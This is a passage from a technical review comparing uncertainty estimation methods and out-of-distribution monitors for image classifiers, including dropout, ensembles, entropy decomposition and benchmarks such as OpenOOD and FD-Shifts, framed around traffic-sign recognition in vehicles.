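| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | T passes | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | M | M passes | M |

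The WideResNet-28 in the earlier timings took about 1 ms per image. At that rate, running five ensemble members one after another would take about 5 ms. Running 30 dropout passes in sequence would take about 30 ms, which is nearly all of the 33 ms between camera frames. Running the passes in parallel shortens the delay but requires more hardware.

Ovadia and colleagues found that an ensemble of five members gave most of the benefit of a much larger one, and that dropout improved little after five passes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that label images pixel by pixel, found that dropout kept improving up to 20 or 30 passes.

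### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit. For M members with outputs p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾, the standard split is:

- total uncertainty = H(average of the outputs)
- aleatoric part = average of H(p⁽¹⁾), …, H(p⁽ᴹ⁾)
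- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The aleatoric part is meant to capture uncertainty inherent in the task, and the epistemic part is meant to capture uncertainty from what the model has not learned. The epistemic part is zero only when all the members give the same output.

Two pairs of outputs with the same average show the difference:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
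|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

An output of (0.5, 0.5) from both ensemble members indicates that the input is ambiguous. This is typical of an input near the decision boundary in a region with plenty of training data, where every training run finds nearly the same boundary. When the members assign high probability to opposite classes, the training data did not determine the answer, so the predictions depended on the random starting weights. This often happens with novel inputs.

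The earlier two-dimensional example shows both cases and a third, in which the method fails. Its training data lie around (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), so they constrain the boundary well near the horizontal axis but poorly far above it. Suppose two ensemble members learn slightly tilted boundaries, x₁ = 0.1x₂ and x₁ = −0.1x₂. Suppose also that they give the right-hand class the probabilities 1/(1 + exp(−3(x₁ − 0.1x₂))) and 1/(1 + exp(−3(x₁ + 0.1x₂))), respectively.

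| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| (0.2, 8) | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The split correctly separates the familiar ambiguous point (0.2, 0) from the novel point (0.2, 8). But (6, 8) is just as novel, and the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty there because the tilt is too small to put the point on different sides of the two boundaries.

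Real ensembles can fail in the same way. The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each ReLU member separately, so every member makes nearly certain predictions far from the data. Disagreement reveals the problem only if the members predict different classes. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

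### Varying the model or the input

A robustness check varies the input to a fixed network, whereas ensembles and dropout vary the network and keep the input fixed. At (0.2, 0), the ensemble members agree perfectly, but a small change in the input alters the prediction. At (0.2, 8), the two members predict different classes, but a robustness check with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the point on either member, because it lies 0.6 from one member's boundary and 1.0 from the other's.

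Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of an image, such as flipped ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* found that the predictions for these copies often differed at the edges of objects and on thin structures, even where dropout showed only moderate uncertainty. Networks that trace blood vessels often make errors in both places.

*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) uses "robustness" to mean how far the model's probabilities can change before the prediction changes. This differs from the robustness radius of an input.

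### Early experiments

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated Monte Carlo dropout with a picture of the digit 1 rotated in 12 steps, running 100 passes on each picture. The network classified the first five pictures as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the pictures classified as 5, the softmax values varied widely from pass to pass, so a high value from any one pass was weak evidence for that class.

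In the experiment with letters, adding members to the ensemble raised the entropy of its predictions much faster than adding passes did for dropout. Dropout still produced almost certain predictions for some letters. Ensembles also made predictions more accurate. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

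Ovadia and colleagues tested how these methods cope with covariate shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives the median and the upper quartile over the distorted test sets:

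| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Rescaled softmax | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout matched the ensemble in the median CIFAR-10 case, but the ensemble was clearly better under severe distortion. Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement under medium or severe shift, so extra capacity did not explain the ensemble's advantage. Applying dropout only before the last layer, which takes less computation, was slightly worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (median 0.136) but better on ImageNet (0.071).

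A monitor's confidence threshold corresponds to a known accuracy only if the confidence is calibrated. With good calibration, about nine in ten predictions made at a confidence of 0.9 are correct, but this no longer holds if calibration worsens in fog.

### Recent results on images

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It includes BatchEnsemble, a method that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. The paper measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and uses it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

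| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | ECE, severe distortion | AUROC, house numbers | Disagreement, ordinary images | Disagreement, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.323 | 0.893 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.037 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

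Only the deep ensemble detected novel images better than the single network did, although dropout improved calibration. The ensemble probably did better because separately trained networks reach different solutions, while dropout produces variations on one solution.

Dropout can do worse than an ordinary network on harder tasks, such as distinguishing similar kinds of animal. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports that dropout reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 40.4% on bird species and from 56.4% to 49.8% on dog breeds, and lowered the OOD detection score in all six comparisons.

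The size of the disagreement also depends on the method. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) reports an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.002 with ten dropout passes, 0.013 with an ensemble and 0.019 with both together. An engineer who switches from dropout to an ensemble therefore has to set a new threshold.

The extra passes may do little to help catch errors on familiar images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet with the same ResNet-50 architecture. Most came within 0.014 AUROC of the ordinary network at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. This AUROC stayed almost constant as distortion reduced accuracy to below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy.

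### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

An engineer can use one ensemble to tell whether an alarm came from ambiguity or from novelty only if its aleatoric and epistemic estimates vary separately. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including ensembles and dropout. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

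Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The correlation was only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's confidence with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. The detector was the best at recognising slightly distorted images and gave no information about which images human annotators disagreed on. But it was the only method they had trained on distortions of that strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of distortion.

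Part of the problem is mathematical. Suppose four of five ensemble members assign a probability of 1 to a sign reading "limit 30", and the fifth assigns 0.9 to that answer and 0.1 to "limit 80". The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 0.09 bits and the epistemic part only 0.05, although four of the five outputs contain no ambiguity. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part when total uncertainty is close enough to zero, which happens only if all the members are very confident in the same answer. They proved the exact limits on the two parts only for two classes, and the general case is still a conjecture.

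Larger networks are usually more confident, so more of their predictions have low total uncertainty. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Aleatoric uncertainty was often better than epistemic uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar classes. Adding ensemble members increased the epistemic share but required more computation.

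Another objection is to the formula itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof by Wimmer and colleagues that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance. With two classes, complete ignorance could mean that members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives an epistemic part of 0.28 bits. The epistemic part is larger, at 1 bit, when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other.

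The alternative is to split the variance of each class's probability. For the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

Some results also favour ensembles. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, constructed a reference estimate by retraining networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training data. They proved that it approaches the true epistemic uncertainty as the data grow, if the model can represent the true probabilities. The estimate has two components, one from the choice of training data and one from the randomness of training. An ensemble captures only the second, which was the larger component in their experiments. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty better than dropout and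 two related methods. Because this result is relative, it is compatible with the high correlations on ImageNet.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention. The same uncertainty can count as either, depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a sign blurred by a dirty lens may be unreadable from one camera but easy to read with a second. *Position* (2025), which reviews the conflicting definitions, recommends choosing scores by the task they must perform rather than by their names. For a runtime monitor, this means testing total entropy and both of its parts on the failures that matter. The epistemic part alone is weak evidence that an input is novel.

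### Cheaper substitutes

BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix and gives each member two short lists of scaling factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million, and all five run in a single batched pass. But the table above shows almost no disagreement among the members. In a smaller test on digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members had nearly identical weights and predictions. The original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

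Other methods make one prediction with one network:

- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how close the feature vector is to the centre of each class.
- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) limits how much each layer can stretch distances and fits a density to the feature vectors, so it is a kind of density-based detector.
- The spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) uses the same limit but replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training data.
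- Evidential networks output a whole distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set.

Gillis and Trappenberg rank DUQ and DDU among the best methods for OOD detection, even though they require little computation. But on ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that DDU was the worst method at recognising slightly distorted images (AUROC 0.675), and they could not run DUQ reliably. The choice of dataset may explain much of this disagreement. In nine of Mucsányi and colleagues' 13 tests, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted their ranking on ImageNet. Evidential networks were the best at detecting their own errors but also made more of them, so they had no overall advantage when they could reject uncertain images.

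In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP detected unfamiliar pathology images better than an ordinary network or dropout did. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, a single network outperformed ensembles of ten networks in accuracy, confidence estimation and the detection of one set of novel images.

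An uncertainty wrapper needs no access to the network's internals. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built one for German traffic signs. A decision tree groups images by conditions such as rain, darkness and motion blur, and separate calibration images supply the error rate for each group. The wrapper also uses earlier frames of the same sign, including the share of them that agree with the current answer. It does not simply multiply the error probabilities of successive frames, because that assumes the errors are independent. Multiplying would give two frames with a 10% chance of error each a 1% chance of both being wrong, which is too low when dirt on the lens affects both.

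## Comparing monitors in benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and compared it with a few others. In a benchmark, researchers run many monitors on the same networks and inputs. This makes it harder to favour one method, but the ranking still depends on the network, which inputs count as bad, whether the monitors are meant to detect novel inputs or the network's errors, and who chose the thresholds.

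A monitor's benchmark results can depend on how its threshold was set. If researchers pick the value that works best on the test images, they rely on labels that engineers won't have on the road, so the result is an upper limit. A threshold set from in-distribution images alone is closer to practice and usually gives worse results. AUROC and AURC don't require a threshold, but they also don't measure how well a monitor performs at a particular one.

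### Novelty detection as a stand-in for error detection

Guérin and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether a good novelty detector is also a good error detector. They used DenseNet and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers. For each training dataset, the ordinary test images served as familiar inputs and nine other datasets served as novel ones: three with new classes, three with covariate shift (brightness, blur and coarse pixels) and three with adversarial attacks. This gives 27 OOD datasets and, with two architectures, 54 tests.

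They first simulated a perfect novelty detector by looking up whether each image was familiar or novel. Its median recall of the network's errors (one minus the miss rate) was below 0.93 on new classes, and even lower under covariate shift and attack.

The CIFAR-10 network from the brightness example shows where the missing errors come from. It gets 93.7% of ordinary test images right, so 10,000 of them contain 630 errors, and a perfect novelty detector accepts all 630. Its recall therefore depends on what else is in the test. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real errors:

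| Images added to the 10,000 ordinary ones | Errors among the added images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of new classes | 10,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 at brightness factor 3 | 4,480 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 of new classes | 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The last row matters most for a vehicle that rarely encounters new classes, because a larger share of its errors occur on familiar inputs, where novelty detection does not help.

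The six real monitors used the highest softmax value, the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw class scores), each of those two scores with ReAct, Mahalanobis distance, and boxes around feature vectors. Guérin and colleagues compared every pair across the 54 tests with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one monitor beats another more consistently than chance would explain. The monitors ranked differently for detecting novelty than for detecting errors. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall of errors but did not stand out on novelty, and ReAct's benefit was most visible on errors.

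The box monitor may have caught more errors than the other five partly because it raised more alarms. It has no threshold to adjust, while the others used the threshold with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Choosing that threshold requires knowing which inputs the monitor should flag.

Guérin and colleagues also measured the effect of excluding misclassified training images when drawing the boxes, as the original design does. Mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain in recall was consistent enough to be statistically significant, but it was much smaller than the variation in recall between tests, which had a standard deviation of about 0.18.

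### Reversed scores in Monitizer

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares monitors automatically. Its main comparison covers 19 monitors on one small, fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits. The monitors are meant to detect novel inputs, so they should flag a slightly noisy digit even if the network classifies it correctly.

The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for some of the monitors. GradNorm scores an input by the size of the gradients it produces, and MDS uses Mahalanobis distance.

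| Novel inputs | GradNorm | MDS, on a GPU | MDS, on a CPU | Energy | Highest raw score | Highest softmax | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 89 | 62 | 55 | 65 | 35 | 61 | 37 |
| Changed contrast | 20 | 64 | 46 | 41 | 59 | 46 | 56 |
| Inverted images | 0 | 100 | 12 | 21 | 79 | 56 | 47 |
| Japanese characters | 84 | 98 | 53 | 82 | 18 | 82 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0 | 100 | 46 | 75 | 25 | 78 | 22 |

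An AUROC of 0 means that the monitor separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order, rating every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. A useless score would get 50. Reversing GradNorm's score would turn the 0 into 100, but it would not help overall, because the 89 on Gaussian noise would become 11. GradNorm probably gets the order wrong because it treats large gradients as a sign of familiarity. Inverted digits and photographs have many more bright pixels than ordinary digits, which are white strokes on black, and bright pixels produce larger values throughout the network.

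Other low figures probably come from a mistake in the sign of the score. The energy score is close to the highest raw score whenever one class leads clearly, so the two should rank images almost identically, but their figures in the table add up to 100 in every row. Softmax and entropy should also agree, since low entropy corresponds to high confidence, but their figures add up to nearly 100 too. The nearest-neighbour detector got 0 on inverted digits and 2 on photographs, as if photographs resembled the training digits more than new digits do.

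Results elsewhere in the paper support this reading. The Gaussian interval monitor has an AUROC of 0 on inverted images, but in a separate test with tuned settings it flagged all of them while accepting 71% of ordinary digits. Azeem and colleagues conclude that the monitors share barely any behaviour. Some of that disagreement might disappear if the signs were made consistent.

The two MDS columns come from the same monitor, network and images. Numbers computed on a CPU and a GPU differed by at most about a millionth, but the standard function for estimating the covariance matrix magnified the difference enough to lower the AUROC on inverted images from 100 to 12. Users should therefore test a Mahalanobis detector on the hardware that will run it.

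Azeem and colleagues also compared four monitors with thresholds. They used a random search to tune each one to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits:

| Monitor | Ordinary digits flagged | Photographs flagged | Noisy digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian intervals | 29% | 99% | 29% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| Boxes | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 8% |

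The Gaussian monitor flagged more photographs than the other monitors, but it also rejected more ordinary digits, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. Three of the four monitors flagged noisy digits about as often as ordinary ones. When Azeem and colleagues instead tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters, using a more systematic search for two of the monitors, the energy score overtook the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits.

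### Thresholds set without bad examples

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compares three monitors on LeNet, a simple convolutional network with about 100,000 weights. The reconstruction monitor uses the input image, the box monitor uses an inner layer, and ODIN uses the output. Ferreira and colleagues set every threshold using familiar images. The 79 test datasets used German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks.

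Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms, TN the number of good inputs accepted and FN the number of bad inputs missed. A perfect monitor has an MCC of 1, and a random one scores about 0. The ten-sign example from the start has two correct alarms, one false alarm, five correct acceptances and two misses, so its MCC is 8/√504, or 0.36.

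On new classes, no monitor reached even that. False alarms here are the share of familiar images flagged, and misses are the share of novel images accepted:

| Familiar images | Novel images | Monitor | MCC | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | Reconstruction | 0.01 | 50% | 49% |
| German signs | Belgian signs | Boxes | 0.23 | 61% | 11% |
| German signs | Belgian signs | ODIN | 0.03 | 99% | 0% |
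| CIFAR-10 | German signs | Reconstruction | 0.02 | 63% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | Boxes | 0.11 | 72% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | ODIN | 0.23 | 61% | 10% |

Results on covariate shift varied widely. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in dense fog. Across all datasets, no monitor was significantly better than the others. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the three monitors are no more accurate than a random one.

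That conclusion is too broad, because some failures come from the thresholds. ODIN divides the raw scores by 1,000 before the softmax, which pushes every confidence value close to an equal share, or 0.0233 with 43 classes. The chosen threshold was 0.0237, so a shift of a few ten-thousandths can switch the monitor from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest confidence on the training images, which should have caused few false alarms. ODIN still rejected 99% of ordinary signs, so something in the set-up evidently did not carry over from training to testing.

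The benchmark still measures the effect of letting the monitor cancel the classifier's output, which AUROC does not capture. On ordinary German traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, and adding a monitor reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10, adding a monitor reduced MCC from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64.

Each monitor also accounted for about 96% or more of the total computing time. On a laptop processor, ODIN took 25 ms per image, the box monitor 53 ms and the reconstruction monitor 222 ms. Henzinger and colleagues reported 0.2 ms for their own box monitor, so speed depends as much on the implementation and its settings as on the method.

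### OpenOOD and the search for a winner

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 30 methods from novelty detection and neighbouring fields in one code base. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to about 40 methods and to ImageNet. It also fixed a flaw in the first version, in which some of the novel images available for training belonged to the same classes as the novel test images. Developers now tune their detectors on validation images whose classes do not appear in the test.

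The benchmark scores near and far novel images separately. The table gives the AUROC of some detectors on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
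| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

ASH, which removes the smaller activations in a late layer before computing a score, is among the best detectors on ImageNet but does worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour detectors rank well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on ImageNet when the out-of-distribution images resemble the training data. ASH also got much worse when Zhang and colleagues moved it from ResNet-50 to transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better there. An engineer therefore can't assume that a ranking from small images will hold for large ones, or that it will hold for a different architecture.

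Near novelty is hard for every method to detect. The best AUROC on near ImageNet images was 0.82, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image. Most earlier papers tested only on images that OpenOOD counts as far, so their figures are better than a vehicle's developer should expect for something like an unfamiliar speed-limit sign.

Zhang and colleagues then added blurred, redrawn and otherwise shifted images of known classes to the set of familiar images. On near novelty, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%, and the softmax detector dropped from 0.76 to 0.61. They consider this a serious weakness because a person would still recognize a dog in a blurred photograph.

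But the classifier got only 54% of this enlarged familiar set right, compared with 76% of the original set. It therefore misclassified nearly half of the images that a detector should accept in this test. A monitor that flags those images scores worse at detecting novelty but better at detecting errors, so the test cannot show whether the alarms were a fault.

### Errors and shifts in one score

Error-detection studies have a different problem because some monitors change the classifier. A different classifier makes different errors, so the monitors are not all tested on the same errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method could improve its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the additional errors were easy to detect. They instead use AURC, which falls both when the classifier makes fewer errors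 and when the monitor ranks them better.

In one of their results, AUROC and AURC rank two monitors differently. ConfidNet, an added module that estimates the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than softmax averaged over dropout passes. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower AURC on CIFAR-100 (0.067, compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet), so a system using dropout would let fewer errors through.

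The FD-Shifts benchmark covers familiar images, covariate shifts and new classes from six image collections. When testing new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out errors on familiar images so that these don't obscure the effect of novelty. The following figures are AURC values for a transformer, multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better. Monte Carlo dropout used 50 passes.

| Test | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
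|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| Wildlife cameras, shifted images | 70.6 | 145 | 170 |
| Tissue samples, shifted images | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 network, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 240 | 219 |
| House-number network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 52.7 | 52.4 | 48.8 |

Mahalanobis distance beat both softmax scores on the new classes but did worse than plain softmax in the other four tests. No published method in the benchmark consistently beat the softmax baselines, with or without dropout. The methods designed to detect novelty did best on new classes that differ greatly from the training data, but their advantage mostly disappeared on classes closer to it.

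Dropout helped the smaller convolutional networks on most familiar and corrupted images. It sometimes made the transformer worse, and on the shifted tissue samples it raised AURC almost fivefold. Because AURC combines accuracy and ranking, the increase could come from either or both. Engineers therefore can't assume that adding dropout to an existing network is safe.

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) also tested dropout, using 30 passes, but only for detecting new classes. Dropout detected them better than the highest softmax value did, especially at the lower levels of difficulty. At most levels, it was only slightly better than the entropy of a single ordinary prediction, so much of the gain came from using entropy as the score, which takes almost no computation.

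Jaeger and colleagues also found that many published comparisons may understate softmax's performance. When one raw score is much higher than the others, the computer rounds the softmax value to exactly 1, and the monitor cannot rank the images that share this value. With standard 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of images on the CIFAR-10 transformer. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit and 0.693 with 16-bit. Dividing the raw scores by a constant before the softmax reduces the problem. On vehicle computers that use 16-bit arithmetic, a poor softmax result may therefore be a rounding error that one line of code can fix.

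### Winners that change with the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in the changing rankings. They tested 22 scores on convolutional networks and transformers trained on four image collections. For each condition, they report the group of scores that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the best one. They compare novel images only with correctly classified familiar ones, so flagging misclassified familiar images does not improve a detector's result on the novelty test.

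| Inputs to detect | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | scores based on class probabilities | scores based on class probabilities |
| Near novel images | energy, highest raw score | no consistent winner |
| Moderately novel images | energy and feature-space scores | reconstruction of the feature vector |
| Far novel images | feature-space scores | what remains of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data |

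The pattern is consistent with FD-Shifts on familiar errors and with OpenOOD's finding that no method is best in every case. It also explains why studies that average over many kinds of novelty disagree, since the average depends on how many near and far datasets each study includes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work best on a new network without using any novel images. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly the feature vectors cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with the final layer's weights. They trained it on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18. The average shortfall from the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for the strongest single fixed choice.

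Comparing a shortlist with a single choice favors the shortlist, because someone still has to pick its best member. Random shortlists of the same size also did fairly well, although the predictor beat them on the ResNet-18 networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist. For a network from a different family, the engineer has to test the detectors directly.

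### The missing robustness check

None of these benchmarks includes a check of the robustness radius:

| Benchmark | Target | Choice of threshold | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guérin and colleagues | novelty and error | best F1 on the test | no | no | no |
| Azeem and colleagues, 19 monitors | novelty | none (AUROC) | no | no | no |
| Ferreira and colleagues | novelty and error | familiar images only | no | no | no |
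| Zhang and colleagues, main results | novelty | none (AUROC) | no | no | no |
| Jaeger and colleagues | error, including under shift | none (AURC) | yes | no | no |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | novelty and error | none (AURC and a variant) | no | no | no |

OpenOOD's results don't include Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles, so the evidence on them still comes from the studies in the previous section. The "MCD" in the results is a different training method.

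The researchers knew of robustness checks, since Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor with a threshold on the radius, and Guérin and colleagues cite detectors that test whether a prediction survives changes to the image or the network. Azeem and colleagues say they left out formal verification because it takes far too long on practical networks, and because a proof about slightly altered signs does not apply to a billboard with an elephant.

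Computation time is a good reason to leave complete verification out of a benchmark, but not to leave out every robustness check. Yan and Weng reported that RR-BS took 17 ms per image on CIFAR-10. At that speed, estimating the radius for 100,000 images would take about half an hour. Larger images and networks would take longer, but a benchmark does not have to run in real time.

One of the scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested, fDBD, does use distance to a decision boundary, but it measures this distance between feature vectors. The last layer is linear, so the distance from a feature vector z to the tie between the predicted class j and a rival i has a simple formula:

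dᵢ(z) = [(wⱼ − wᵢ) · z + bⱼ − bᵢ] / ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖

Here w and b are the final layer's weights and offsets for each class. fDBD averages this distance over the rival classes and divides by the distance of z from the average training vector. This gives a novelty score, not an estimate of the robustness radius. A tiny change in the image can move the feature vector a long way, so a large dᵢ guarantees little about robustness to changes in the input. If the earlier layers stretch distances by at most a factor L, the robustness radius is at least the smallest dᵢ divided by L, but L is usually very large in conventionally trained networks.

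The success of fDBD on far novel images is therefore not evidence for or against robustness checks. The benchmarks also do not show that such checks are worse than the monitors tested.

### What a fair comparison would need

A benchmark could settle the question by running robustness checks, activation-pattern monitors, density-based detectors, ensembles and dropout on the same task. The studies above already provide most of its parts.

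A benchmark should test the monitors on the same trained networks, including at least one transformer, with several training runs of each. Some methods need a different network, such as an ensemble or a network with a small Lipschitz constant. For these, AURC or the number of undetected errors per 1,000 inputs would reflect any change in accuracy as well as the quality of the alarms.

A benchmark should include ordinary errors, covariate shifts of increasing severity, new classes both similar to and unlike the training classes, and several attacks, with separate results for each. These results could be grouped into the three categories of Dario and colleagues (operating conditions, OOD and OMS). The benchmark should also record whether the network classified each image correctly, so that the same data can be used to measure how well monitors detect both novel inputs and errors. An overall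 score is meaningful only with a stated estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Researchers should set every monitor's threshold on familiar validation images, at the same false alarm rate. They should also report the false alarm rate on the test images, which may be higher. They should decide in advance whether high or low values of each score raise an alarm, compute softmax with enough numerical precision and repeat the measurements on the target hardware. They should time single images, because averages over large batches hide the delay that a vehicle would experience.

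The test also has to contain enough errors to measure the miss rate precisely. Azeem and colleagues use the standard formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the measured rate and n the number of cases. With 100 errors and a miss rate of 25%, the margin is about 8.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,800 errors. Collecting that many from the digit network of Liu and colleagues, which misreads 1.38% of its inputs, would require around 130,000 ordinary test images.

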